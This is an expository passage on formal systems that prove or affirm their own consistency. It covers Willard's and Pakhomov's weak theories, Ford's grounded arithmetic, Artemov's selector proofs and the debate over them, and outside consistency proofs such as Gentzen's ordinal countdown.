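The negative entries apply to consistent systems that treat arithmetic in the usual way. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) adds that the tableau systems can recognise that a generalised form of floating-point multiplication, the approximate kind that computers use, is a total function, but cannot do so for ordinary multiplication.

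Willard can start from any consistent extension A of PA and build a self-justifying system that proves a counterpart of every theorem of A of the form "every number has property P", where P is checkable. If A is PA + Con(PA), one of these theorems is Con(PA), so the new system proves a counterpart of it and thereby affirms PA's consistency as well as its own. However, the system is too weak to prove that the counterparts are equivalent to the original theorems.

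Löb's theorem also applies in a modified form. Willard shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system proves A, then A" for every A stating that all numbers have some checkable property. Such a system can prove a restricted version, which limits A's claim about all numbers to those that are not unusually large. In one system, x qualifies if x < v − 1 for some number v. This excludes some numbers if there is a largest number, which the system does not rule out.

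Willard admits that the systems are awkward, but sees them as a partial answer to the question of how people find the energy to prove theorems when no conventional axiom system can assume its own consistency. The later paper adds that practical work does not need short proofs that enormous numbers exist. If we start with 2, squaring 100 times gives a number with more than 10³⁰ binary digits, while doubling 100 times gives one with only 102. This is an argument that weak arithmetic is useful, but it gives no reason to believe that it is consistent.

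The systems affirm their own consistency because each contains an axiom of Kleene's kind. Willard proved that this axiom introduces no inconsistency into these systems if A is consistent. The axiom would be there even if A were inconsistent, so someone who doubts the systems' consistency would have to rely on Willard's proof and on the consistency of A.

### A set theory that derives its own consistency

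*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) describes a theory with no axiom about proofs or consistency. Its intended universe is built in levels. The lowest level is empty, and each later level consists of all the subsets of the one before. The first six levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members, and the next has 2 to the power 65,536.

The core of the theory, called H, has three kinds of axiom. Sets with the same members are identical. For any set and any property that a formula can express, the members with that property form a set. Every set x has a lowest level that includes all the members of x. The full theory adds infinitely many axioms, which state that 0 exists, that 1 exists, that 2 exists, and so on, where each number is the set of all smaller numbers. The full theory does not prove that every number has a successor, so the results of Pudlák and Solovay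 do not apply to it.

A simple argument from outside the full theory shows that it is consistent. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, so it mentions only finitely many of the numbers. If we stop building levels a little above the largest of these, we get a finite universe in which all the axioms used are true. A contradiction cannot be true there, so the proof cannot end in one.

The theory can carry out a version of this argument because its levels grow quickly. If p is a number in the theory, so is every smaller number, and the number of members in the level associated with p is about a tower of p twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). That level is large enough to contain a finite universe in which all the axioms in the proof with code p are true.

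Pakhomov's own proof uses elementary arithmetic (EA), which proves that 2ˣ always exists but does not prove that towers of 2s of every height exist. EA proves that if the tower of height p exists, p does not code a proof of a contradiction in a higher-order version of H. Pakhomov then shows that this higher-order theory proves that all numbers have a given checkable property exactly when EA proves it for the numbers whose towers exist. The higher-order theory therefore proves its own consistency. Pakhomov then treats the first-order theory.

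H alone proves that the full theory is consistent, and H is clearly consistent itself, because its axioms are true in a universe that contains only the empty set. A small, trusted part of a system can establish the consistency of the whole if it can check calculations, because it would then contradict itself if the whole system were inconsistent. H cannot check calculations, because it does not prove that any number above 0 exists, so its proof does not establish that the full theory is consistent. If a number p coded a contradiction in the full theory, H could consistently prove that there is no such number as p. In the one-object universe, "no number codes a contradiction" is true because 0 is the only number.

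A reader can follow Pakhomov's proof and understand why the theory has no contradiction. But to conclude that no actual proof ends in a contradiction, the reader must believe that the codes of actual proofs exist, along with the enormous levels associated with them. Someone who believes this already accepts the full theory. Chow's ultrafinitist, Ulphia, would doubt that the levels exist.

### A new word for "provable"

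Whittle's own proposal keeps all of PA's arithmetic. It forms a theory S by adding a new predicate Pr, intended to mean "provable in S", to a theory T that we already accept. The simplest version adds an axiom that only sentences are provable and two rules: from A, infer Pr(A), and from not-A, infer not-Pr(A).

S then has a two-line proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable. T proves that 0 is not 1, so by the rule for negations S proves ¬Pr(0 = 1). Whittle shows that if T is sound, so is S. Gödel's theorem does not apply to S because S does not prove both D2 and D3 for Pr. S proves that a sentence is unprovable only when it proves the sentence false, so it can neither prove nor disprove a sentence that means "I am not provable". The simplest version also cannot prove the general claim that no sentence is provable along with its negation, but Whittle develops a more elaborate version that can.

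Whittle considers the objection that the rules work equally well if Pr means "true", and replies that Pr means "provable" because we intend it to, and that no theory by itself fixes its intended interpretation. This is a fair point about meaning, but S also has an ordinary arithmetical formula for provability in S. If T contains enough arithmetic and S is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to that formula, so S does not prove Con(S). S therefore cannot prove that Pr(0 = 1) is equivalent to the existence of a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1.

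The rule for negations is correct only if S is consistent, so someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the rule. We could give the same two-line proof even if T were inconsistent. Whittle instead offers S as a way for people who accept a theory to express that they also accept its consistency, as they presumably do.

### Grounded arithmetic

In grounded arithmetic, Bryan Ford changes the logic so that we may assert a statement only if a computation that finishes supports it (Ford, 2026, *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*). If the computation never finishes, we can derive neither the statement nor its negation. Logics that allow such gaps are called paracomplete. The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", causes no contradiction because it has no settled value. The basic version, from *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenkovic, 2025), is consistent and proves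 every statement that is true in this computational sense.

A stronger version called reflective grounded arithmetic, or RGA, adds "for all". RGA counts a universal statement as true if its own proof search finds a proof that works for an arbitrary number, and as false if the search refutes a particular case. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) proves that RGA is consistent, even though RGA proves that all sums and products exist, which Willard's systems cannot do. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines, within RGA, a truth predicate for RGA's whole language. No consistent classical system with arithmetic can have such a predicate for its own language.

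None of this means that RGA proves its own consistency. Ford shows that for some properties RGA proves every particular case but not the universal statement, which has no settled value. RGA also cannot prove that its unbounded searches have definite yes-or-no answers, and searching all of its proofs for a contradiction is an unbounded search. Ford proves RGA's consistency separately in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. That proof may well persuade someone who doubts RGA, if they trust higher-order logic and the program.

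## The dispute over whether arithmetic can prove its own consistency after all

Most systems that affirm their own consistency have weak arithmetic, an unusual definition of proof, or an axiom added for the purpose. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA and its ordinary proofs, and argues that logicians have been trying to prove the wrong statement in it. He first made the case in a 2019 preprint, later revised as *The Provability of Consistency* (2020). A journal published a shorter version in 2025, and a survey followed in 2026.

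### Is Con(PA) too strong?

Let C(n) be the arithmetical sentence meaning that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. We can then express PA's consistency as a single sentence or as a series:

- Con(PA): ∀x ¬Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)
- The consistency series: C(0), C(1), C(2), and so on

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it can prove of each derivation in PA that it does not end in a contradiction, because this takes only a finite check. But it cannot prove Con(PA), the single sentence stating that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Artemov thinks that Hilbert meant the series of separate statements when he spoke of consistency, and that logicians replaced it with a stronger claim.

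The main argument concerns nonstandard numbers. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is false in some models of PA, but only because a nonstandard number, which cannot code a real proof, satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. The series concerns only ordinary numbers, whereas PA can prove Con(PA) only if Con(PA) also holds for nonstandard numbers. On Artemov's reading, Gödel showed that PA cannot rule out infinite "proofs" of 0 = 1, which Hilbert never required.

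Artemov also appeals to Hilbert's words and practice. Hilbert wrote in 1928 that a general statement about numbers "comes to assert something when a numeral is given". His method for proving consistency was to transform a given derivation into a form that could not contain a contradiction. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) concedes that Hilbert never explicitly defined consistency as a series, and claims only that he worked as if it were one.

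Neither Hilbert nor Gödel thought in the early 1930s that the second theorem had ended Hilbert's programme. This gives Artemov less support than it seems to, because Gödel's reason was that the formal system might be unable to express some finitary proofs, whereas Artemov claims to have a proof that PA can express.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected on FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, that nonstandard models have nothing to do with what Con(PA) means. Heck (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, points out that we interpret the variables in Con(PA) as ranging over the ordinary numbers, and that Con(PA) is then true exactly when PA is consistent. Nonstandard models do affect whether PA can prove Con(PA), since PA proves only what is true in all its models, but that is a separate question. Heck compares Con(PA) to the Paris–Harrington theorem,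 a truth about finite combinatorics that PA cannot prove. That theorem is also false in some nonstandard models, yet the usual formula for it seems a perfectly good translation.

Artemov's reply in the same thread compares infinite proofs to infinite computations. In some models of infinite computation, the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) has a solution, but this does not make us doubt that it is undecidable. Artemov regards the results of allowing infinite proofs as a similar curiosity. The comparison does not answer Heck, because it depends on Con(PA) being about infinite proofs, which Heck denies.

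Artemov (2025) later formalized the argument in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, aiming to show that "PA is consistent" is equivalent in PA to the series, and that Con(PA) is stronger. But to prove the equivalence in PA, Artemov has to write "PA is consistent" as a formula, and that formula, ∀x ¬Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝), is Con(PA). The other side of the equivalence becomes a single formula meaning "every sentence in the series is true". So the proof in PA shows that Con(PA) is equivalent to the truth of the whole series.

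Con(PA) is still stronger than the series in that adding it to PA yields new theorems, whereas adding the series yields none because PA already proves every member. But any true statement that all numbers have some checkable property is stronger than the series of its instances in the same way if PA cannot prove it, so this does not show that Con(PA) misrepresents consistency. Artemov does not want to abandon Con(PA) either, and at the end of the 2019 debate suggested using the series to assess Hilbert's programme and Con(PA) for virtually everything else in proof theory.

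### What a selector proof is

In the same debate, Artemov wrote that a scheme is finitarily provable if each of its instances is. Chow replied that any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, however abstract, would then make the conjecture finitarily provable, because we can check each even number separately. Artemov's definition of a selector proof avoids this by requiring more than a proof of each instance. A selector proof of a series F₀, F₁, F₂, … in PA consists of:

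- a selector, which is a mechanical procedure s that turns each number n into a proof of Fₙ in PA;
- a verifier, which is an ordinary finite proof in PA that the procedure always succeeds, or ∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜Fₓ⌝).

The procedure must be primitive recursive, meaning a program can carry it out using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves every instance of it, but PA might be unable to prove that it proves every instance.

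Artemov argues that mathematicians use selector proofs all the time without naming them. One example is complete induction, which says that for any formula ψ, if ψ holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then ψ holds of every number. To prove this for a given ψ, we apply ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of every number below x". Each ψ needs its own induction axiom, and PA cannot state the result for all ψ in one sentence. Textbooks still treat complete induction as provable in PA, because an obviously correct recipe yields a proof for each ψ. Artemov thinks that if this counts as a proof in PA, a selector proof of consistency should count too.

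Andrei Popescu, another participant on FOM, questioned the comparison with PA's induction axioms. A machine can use those axioms just by manipulating symbols, but to show that PA proves every instance of a scheme, we have to reason about PA. Complete induction also differs from consistency because PA has no single sentence that covers every ψ, so someone who settles for the series in the case of consistency does so even though Con(PA) is available.

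Heck raised a further worry. If PA together with schematic proofs is a stronger system than PA, Hilbert would need a proof that this stronger system is consistent. Artemov's answer is that selector proofs add no theorems to PA. Take F₇, for example. The verifier shows that s(7) codes a proof of F₇, and s(7) is a particular number m that we can calculate. For any particular number m and sentence A, PA proves

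Prf(m, ⌜A⌝) → A

If m codes a proof of A, then PA proves A, and so proves the implication. If m does not code a proof of A, PA can confirm this by calculation, and so proves the implication because its "if" part is false. So PA proves F₇ in the ordinary way. Artemov calls this principle explicit reflection and credits Gödel with noticing it in 1938. Löb's theorem does not apply to it, because that theorem concerns □A → A, where □A means only that some proof of A exists, while explicit reflection specifies the proof.

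### An easier case than PA

Start with PA and keep adding consistency statements. Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ be PA₀ + Con(PA₀), let PA₂ be PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on. PA^ω is the system that has all of these axioms. In 2021 M. Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with the following proof, in PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent:

1. Take any derivation D in PA^ω. It is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the added axioms. Suppose that the last of these is Con(PA₂). Then D is a derivation in PA₃.
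2. Con(PA₃) is also an axiom of PA^ω.
3. So D does not end in 0 = 1.

Artemov replied that nothing is wrong with the argument. We can calculate from D which consistency axiom to use, and PA can verify that this always works, so the argument is a selector proof. It does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because it does not yield a proof of the single sentence Con(PA^ω). Such a proof could use only finitely many axioms, but the argument needs new consistency axioms as D uses later axioms.

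The example also shows that the proof relies on an axiom stating that PA₃ contains no contradiction, which will not reassure someone who suspects that it does.

### The selector proof for PA

PA has no consistency axioms to draw on. Artemov's selector instead uses the device behind PA's short proofs that it has no short contradiction: a truth definition for formulas up to a fixed level of complexity, which depends on how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. Given a derivation D, the selector works as follows:

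1. Find a level n high enough to cover every formula in D.
2. Write down a truth definition Trₙ for that level. For each formula A it covers, PA proves that Trₙ(⌜A⌝) is equivalent to A.
3. Prove that each axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the rules of inference preserve this property. Working down the derivation, show that every line satisfies Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

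The result is a proof in PA that D does not end in a contradiction. All the steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always produce such a proof:

∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜C(x)⌝)

Heck at first thought that PA could not prove this, because the level n changes with the derivation and PA has no truth definition in which n is a variable. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), posted eight days later, Heck accepted that PA can prove it. The verifier only has to show that certain texts are correct proofs. Those texts contain truth definitions of ever higher levels, but the verifier itself does not have to use them all.

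The rising levels also explain why Gödel's theorem does not rule out the proof. If all the selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part W of PA, PA could combine the results into a proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out, because PA can prove for any such W that whatever W proves is true. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, established this for selector proofs in general. *Non-Compact Proofs* calls a selector proof compact if it stays within a finite part of PA, and concludes that Gödel's theorem excludes only compact proofs of PA's consistency.

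Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, found much of this familiar and saw no new philosophical insight in Artemov's proof. Andrzej Mostowski's reflexivity theorem of 1952 had already shown that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and set theory has similar results. Artemov (2019), in a message headed *Please post this version*, replied that we can rely on PA's proof that part of PA is consistent only if we already trust PA. An inconsistent system also proves its own consistency. Artemov therefore starts with an informal proof of consistency and formalises it in PA only afterwards.

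### From "there is a proof" to "it is so"

In September 2025, Artemov presented the work at a seminar of the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow under the title *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*. The seminar's page also offers discussion slides that state the main objection clearly, but it does not name their author.

One critic of Artemov agrees with him about what PA is, what consistency means, and how informal arithmetic works. Informal arithmetic uses PA's axioms to reason about the ordinary numbers, so there Con(PA) means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. An informal proof of this from PA's axioms would translate into a formal proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov's verifier proves instead that, for each n, PA has a proof that n does not code a contradiction. To infer from this that n does not code a contradiction, we need to assume that what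 PA proves is true, and PA cannot prove that reflection principle.

Artemov can reply with explicit reflection. For any particular number, such as 7, PA can get from "s(7) codes a proof of C(7)" to C(7). But consistency concerns all numbers at once, and the general principle would be

∀x [Prf(s(x), ⌜C(x)⌝) → C(x)]

Together with the verifier, this gives ∀x C(x), which is Con(PA). So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the general principle. Anyone who concludes from the verifier that PA has no contradiction has to take this step outside PA.

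We could permit the step by adding a rule such as Joseph Shoenfield's restricted ω-rule, which allows us to infer "every number has F" when a computable procedure yields a proof for each number. In the survey, Artemov notes that this rule lets PA prove Con(PA), and that Ford uses a new rule to extend reflective grounded arithmetic so that it proves its single consistency sentence. Selector proofs use no such rules, so they add no theorems to PA and do not reach the general conclusion.

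The slides allow that selector proofs could count as a new kind of proof, but object to calling the resulting system PA, because it has more expressive and deductive power than PA. Artemov replies that PA's theorems stay the same. Both sides agree on which sentences PA proves, but disagree about what it takes for PA to prove a general claim.

PA + ¬Con(PA), the system discussed earlier, proves its own consistency by Artemov's standard and its own inconsistency by the usual one. It is consistent if PA is, but it proves the sentence that denies its own consistency. Artemov's method works for every extension of PA with machine-recognisable axioms, so this system also has a selector proof of its own consistency series.

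### How far selector proofs reach

Gadsby takes no side on whether selector proofs show that PA proves its own consistency, but gives an exact test for when they exist. Let F be a property that a machine can check. PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x)

The argument runs in both directions, and PA can carry it out:

- Suppose that PA proves F(n) for every n, but that F(n) is false for some n. PA can check that n, so it also proves that F(n) is false, and is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, every number has F.
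- Suppose instead that if PA is consistent, every number has F. Take any n. If F(n) is true, PA proves it by checking. If F(n) is false, PA must be inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including F(n).

For checkable properties, then, a selector proof can establish only what PA could prove in the ordinary way if it assumed its own consistency. For the consistency series, the test is whether PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". It obviously does, so the selector proof is much less surprising than it first appears.

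The test also shows that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019. Such a proof would require PA to prove that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Giving a selector proof that a selector works does not help, since Gadsby shows that whenever PA has such a proof, one selector would have been enough.

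The table compares the three standards of proof, assuming that PA is sound.

| Claim about every number n | Does PA prove each case? | Does PA have a selector proof? | Does PA prove the single general sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + 0 = n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA | Yes | Yes | No |
| n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA + Con(PA) | Yes | No | No |

PA has selector proofs of the consistency of some stronger systems, including PA plus a weakened consistency axiom called slow consistency. Gadsby also lists the Paris–Harrington theorem among the results that PA can prove in this way. A defender of Artemov could therefore answer Heck by treating that theorem and consistency alike. But the defender would then have to say that PA proves the Paris–Harrington theorem, which is well known because PA does not prove it in the usual sense.

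*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to ZF set theory and many of its extensions. Given a derivation, the selector lists the axioms used in it and produces a proof in ZF that those axioms are consistent, and therefore that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Grobner does not present this as a challenge to Gödel's theorem. On this view, one procedure can produce a separate proof for each derivation, even though the system cannot prove the single sentence stating that no derivation ends in 0 = 1.

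### A selector that works for inconsistent systems

A familiar objection to self-proofs applies to Artemov's claim. An inconsistent system proves everything, so what do we gain from a proof of T's consistency in T? Artemov (2026), in *Two Models of Consistency*, calls this "a wrong question". An informal mathematical proof gives us the reason to believe that T is consistent, and formalising it in T checks that it used no assumptions from outside T. Artemov maintains that the informal proof would fail if T were inconsistent.

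This is a reasonable reply to the Bayesian argument against self-proofs, which concerned only the fact that a proof exists. It means that the informal part has to do all the persuading. Artemov's own example of a trivial selector shows how little the formal part can do. Given a number n, the trivial selector does the following:

1. Check whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.
2. If it does not, output the calculation that confirms this.
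3. If it does, take that proof of 0 = 1 and use explosion to derive C(n), the false sentence that n does not code such a proof.

The output is a proof of C(n) in either case, and PA can prove that it always will be. The trivial selector therefore meets the formal definition of a selector proof. It also works for an inconsistent system. Let T be PA with the axiom "0 = 1" added, and let d be the code of the one-line proof consisting of this axiom. The selector checks d, which does code a proof of 0 = 1, and then outputs a proof in T that d does not code such a proof.

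Heck had made a closely related point on FOM. A weak fragment of PA proves that every theory containing a little arithmetic proves each member of its own consistency series. This holds even for PA + "0 = 1". Heck compared the resulting notion of consistency to Rosser's, which many theories can also prove of themselves. Artemov replied that the 2019 paper had considered and rejected this notion. Heck answered that Artemov's informal proof is just an informal version of a proof that PA satisfies this notion.

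Artemov agrees that the trivial selector does not prove PA consistent. If n did code a contradiction, the selector would give only a "fake proof" that n did not. The serious selector relies on a reason why the derivation cannot reach 0 = 1. Artemov concedes that no formal criterion separates the two, so we have to judge informally. He adds that logicians also judge informally when they refuse to accept Rosser's sentence as a statement of consistency.

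The two judgements differ somewhat, however. With Rosser's sentence, we judge whether a sentence means that the system is consistent. The trivial and serious selectors prove the same sentences, so with them we have to judge whether a proof gives us good reason to believe its conclusion.

The serious selector also works for inconsistent systems. Artemov's 2024 paper applies it to any T that extends PA, without assuming that T is consistent. We can try it on PA + "0 = 1" and the one-line derivation of 0 = 1:

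1. T proves that 0 = 1 satisfies the truth definition, because 0 = 1 is an axiom of T.
2. T also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy the truth definition, because PA proves this.
3. T concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of the derivation.

Each step is a correct proof in T, but the conclusion is false. Nobody would be fooled, because the informal argument relies on the truth of the axioms and 0 = 1 is obviously false. But a contradiction may be much harder to spot, as it was in Frege's system, and readers who accepted the axioms of such a system would also accept an informal proof that relied on them. Artemov is right that the informal proof fails for an inconsistent system, in the sense that it relies on something false, but readers may be unable to tell.

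For PA, the informal proof relies on induction for formulas of every complexity, since the selector needs more induction as the formulas in D become more complex. A mathematician who accepts all of this induction can find the proof convincing, but could already argue that PA is consistent because its axioms are true and true axioms do not lead to contradictions. Someone who doubts induction for very complex formulas will distrust the selector's output for exactly the derivations that use such formulas.

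Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself", but sees a benefit in not having to trust anything else. On the usual view, proving T consistent takes a new principle, proving the enlarged system consistent takes another, and so on without end. Formalising the proof in T shows that the proof needs only T's axioms to deal with each particular derivation. It does not cover the step from all those separate proofs to the conclusion that T has no contradiction, which requires us to trust what T proves.

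The survey also claims that we would no longer have to trust infinitely many derivations, because we could check one finite certificate by hand or with an independent proof checker. Artemov thinks this removes a supposed barrier to AI systems and automated theorem provers that verify themselves. But the same checker would accept the trivial selector's certificate for PA + "0 = 1". A checker can confirm that a certificate is a correct proof in T, but we still need some other reason to believe T's axioms.

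## Proving consistency from outside the system

Two well-known proofs from outside PA are meant to give us a reason to believe that PA is consistent. One relies on the claim that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. The other, by Gentzen, relies on the claim that a countdown through the ordinals below ε₀ always ends.

### The natural numbers satisfy the axioms

The simpler proof takes four lines:

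1. Every axiom of PA is true of the natural numbers.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. So every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers.
4. "0 = 1" is false of them, so PA does not prove it.

Chow points out that mathematicians argue this way whenever they show that a set of axioms is consistent by giving an example that satisfies them. The proof can be carried out in ZFC and in much weaker theories, and by the ordinary standards of mathematics it establishes consistency.

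Line 1 contains the main assumption. PA has an induction axiom for every formula, including formulas like "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w...", continued to any length. The proof assumes that each of these formulas is definitely true or false of any given numbers. We can understand the question of whether PA is consistent without this assumption, because we only have to make sense of arbitrarily long strings of symbols.

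### Gentzen's countdown

Gentzen's proof avoids using the concept of truth for complicated formulas. It uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, but Chow shows how to write the required ones as finite nested lists.

A list is either the empty list, or a finite row of lists inside a pair of brackets. To compare two lists, go through their members from left to right. At the first difference, the list with the larger member is larger. If one list runs out before any difference appears, the longer list is larger. A list is an ordinal if its members are themselves ordinals and never increase from left to right. Here are some ordinals in increasing order:

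| List | Usual name |
|---|---|
| | 0 |
| (( )) | 1 |
| (( ),) | 2 |
| ((( ))) | ω |
| ((( )),) | ω + 1 |
| ((( )), (( ))) | ω·2 |
| ((( ),)) | ω² |

The ordinal ω is larger than every ordinary number because its only member is (( )), while every member of 1, 2, 3 and so on is the smaller list ( ). Epsilon-zero (ε₀) is the first ordinal too large to write as a list of this kind.

Now count down from ω·2, making the list smaller at every step:

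- ((( )), (( )))
- ((( )),)
- ((( )),)
- ((( )),)
- ((( )))
- (( ),)
- (( ))
-

In the first step, the second member shrank from (( )) to ( ), which allowed us to add more copies of ( ) after it. We added two, but we could have added a million. The countdown would then have taken longer, but it would still have ended, because each later step has to remove at least one copy until we reach ω. From ω we have to drop to some ordinary number, and an ordinary countdown follows.

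Gentzen's proof relies on the principle that no program can produce smaller and smaller ordinals of this kind for ever. Chow argues for it by induction on the height of a list, which is the number of opening brackets before the first closing one. Suppose that every countdown through lists of smaller height ends. In a countdown, the first member of the list never increases, and its height is smaller than that of the whole list, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, the number of copies of that member at the front cannot increase, so it eventually stops changing too. The same reasoning applies to the next, smaller member, and so on. These members form a countdown of smaller height, so there are only finitely many of them. Once they have all stopped changing, the list cannot shrink any further.

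PA can carry out this argument for lists up to any fixed height, but not for all heights at once.

Waxman, in *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?*, sets out how the principle leads to consistency:

1. Gentzen assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA.
2. A mechanical procedure turns any derivation of a contradiction into another derivation of a contradiction, with a smaller ordinal.
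3. So if PA had a contradiction, we could repeat the procedure and produce smaller and smaller ordinals for ever.
4. No program can do that, so PA has no contradiction.

Kurt Schütte's later version of the proof makes it easier to see where ε₀ comes from. Schütte replaces induction with a rule that infers "every number has F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. A derivation becomes an infinite tree, and an ordinal measures its height. Schütte then removes the lemmas from the tree, starting with the most complex. Each time the maximum complexity of the lemmas falls by one level, the height may grow from α to ω^α. A derivation in PA has lemmas of only finite complexity, so this happens finitely many times and the height stays below ε₀. A derivation without lemmas contains only parts of its conclusion, and it is easy to check that none ends in a contradiction.

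All of Gentzen's argument except line 4 can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), and line 4 is added as an axiom. Waxman compares PRA plus this axiom with PA in terms of which properties induction covers and how far up the ordinals it extends.

| System | Properties that induction covers | How far induction reaches |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | Those that a simple program can check | Every ordinal below ω to the power ω |
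| PA | All those that arithmetical formulas express | Every ordinal below ε₀ |
| Gentzen's system | Those that a simple program can check | ε₀ itself |

Gentzen's system is therefore neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, but it does not prove all of PA's induction axioms. Gödel's theorem implies that no system weaker than PA proves Con(PA). People often conclude that only a stronger system could, and Chow uses Gentzen's system as a counterexample. The web page *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* makes the same correction with a cruder example, ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent", which proves that ZFC is consistent but is not stronger than ZFC.

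### Must the premises be more doubtful than the system?

Even if an outside proof need not come from a stronger system, it might still have to rely on something more doubtful. Studtmann (2007), in *Mathematical Knowledge*, raised this worry on the FOM mailing list for discussion, without endorsing it. In this argument, a consistency proof needs a stronger theory, which is more likely to be inconsistent. Proving that theory consistent would require a still stronger one, and so on.

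Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, attributes a similar view to the logicians Evert Beth and Paul Cohen. Cohen wrote that proving a system consistent takes methods "more powerful than those of the system itself". If "more powerful" means "proves everything the system proves and more", this is false, as Gentzen's system shows. Detlefsen therefore reads Cohen as claiming that the premises of any consistency proof for T are more doubtful than the premises of any proof in T.

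A sceptic wants to conclude that the premises are more doubtful than T as a whole. If T has finitely many axioms, this follows at once, because a single proof can use them all. But PA has infinitely many axioms, and a proof can use only finitely many of them. To help the sceptic extend the argument to theories like PA, Detlefsen introduces the notion of an *epistemically compact* theory, in which some finite set of axioms is as doubtful as all the axioms together.

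The argument that PA is compact starts from induction axioms that are too long for anyone ever to study. Our only reason to believe such an axiom is that it has the right form. Detlefsen infers that we can be no more confident in it than in the claim that every axiom of that form is true. If so, this one axiom, together with PA's few axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, is as doubtful as the whole of PA.

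Detlefsen then turns compactness against the view it was meant to help:

1. Let W be a finite part of PA that is as doubtful as PA.
2. Then Con(W) is as doubtful as Con(PA).
3. PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, so it proves Con(W) from some finite set of axioms, A.
4. So Con(W) is no more doubtful than A.
5. So Con(PA) is no more doubtful than A.

We can prove Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, in one line by taking Con(PA) as a premise. That premise is no more doubtful than A, the set of premises of a proof in PA. So it is false that a proof of Con(PA) needs premises more doubtful than PA's. This argument fails if PA is not compact, but then the sceptic can no longer draw conclusions about the whole theory from single proofs.

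The argument that compactness makes the whole of PA as safe as its finite parts is hard to accept. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that at least one induction axiom is false. The chance that a particular one is false may be far smaller, even if we know only its form. Similarly, we can be certain that some ticket in a large lottery will win and still be confident that ours won't. Someone who distrusts induction only for very complex formulas will also find every finite part of PA safer than the whole.

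Detlefsen has a second argument, which needs much weaker assumptions. List PA's axioms in order, and consider how doubtful the first ten are together, then the first hundred, and so on. If doubts obey the usual laws of probability, the doubt grows as close as we like to our doubt about PA as a whole. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that PA has a false axiom, but only a 1 percent chance that PA is inconsistent. Some finite set of axioms then has more than a 1 percent chance of including a false one. If a proof in PA uses them all, its premises are together more doubtful than Con(PA), the only premise of the one-line proof. Apart from the laws of probability, this argument assumes only that PA's consistency is less doubtful than its truth, which is reasonable because truth requires more.

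Detlefsen admits that nobody would learn anything from the one-line proof. A defender of Beth and Cohen could narrow their claim to say that any *useful* consistency proof has premises at least as doubtful as those of any proof in the system. Detlefsen replies that nobody has given a reason to believe this. Gödel's theorem is about which sentences follow from which, and it doesn't limit how believable a sentence outside PA can be. We have to examine the premises of each outside proof and decide whether we believe them.

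### What Gentzen's proof offers a doubter

Hermann Weyl reportedly joked that Gentzen had justified induction up to ω by using induction up to ε₀. Alfred Tarski reportedly joked that the proof had raised his confidence in arithmetic "by an epsilon", a mathematical term for a tiny quantity.

The philosopher Crispin Wright argued that we must already understand the natural numbers to understand the ordinals up to ε₀, so anyone who trusts Gentzen's proof has already given up any doubt about the natural numbers. Waxman replies that understanding comes in degrees. We can follow the rules for nested lists, and apply induction to properties that a simple program can check, without believing that every arithmetical formula has a definite meaning. PA's induction axioms require that belief, but Gentzen's system does not.

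The proof also rules out the view that PA is inconsistent but Gentzen's system is consistent, which a careful mathematician could have held before 1936.

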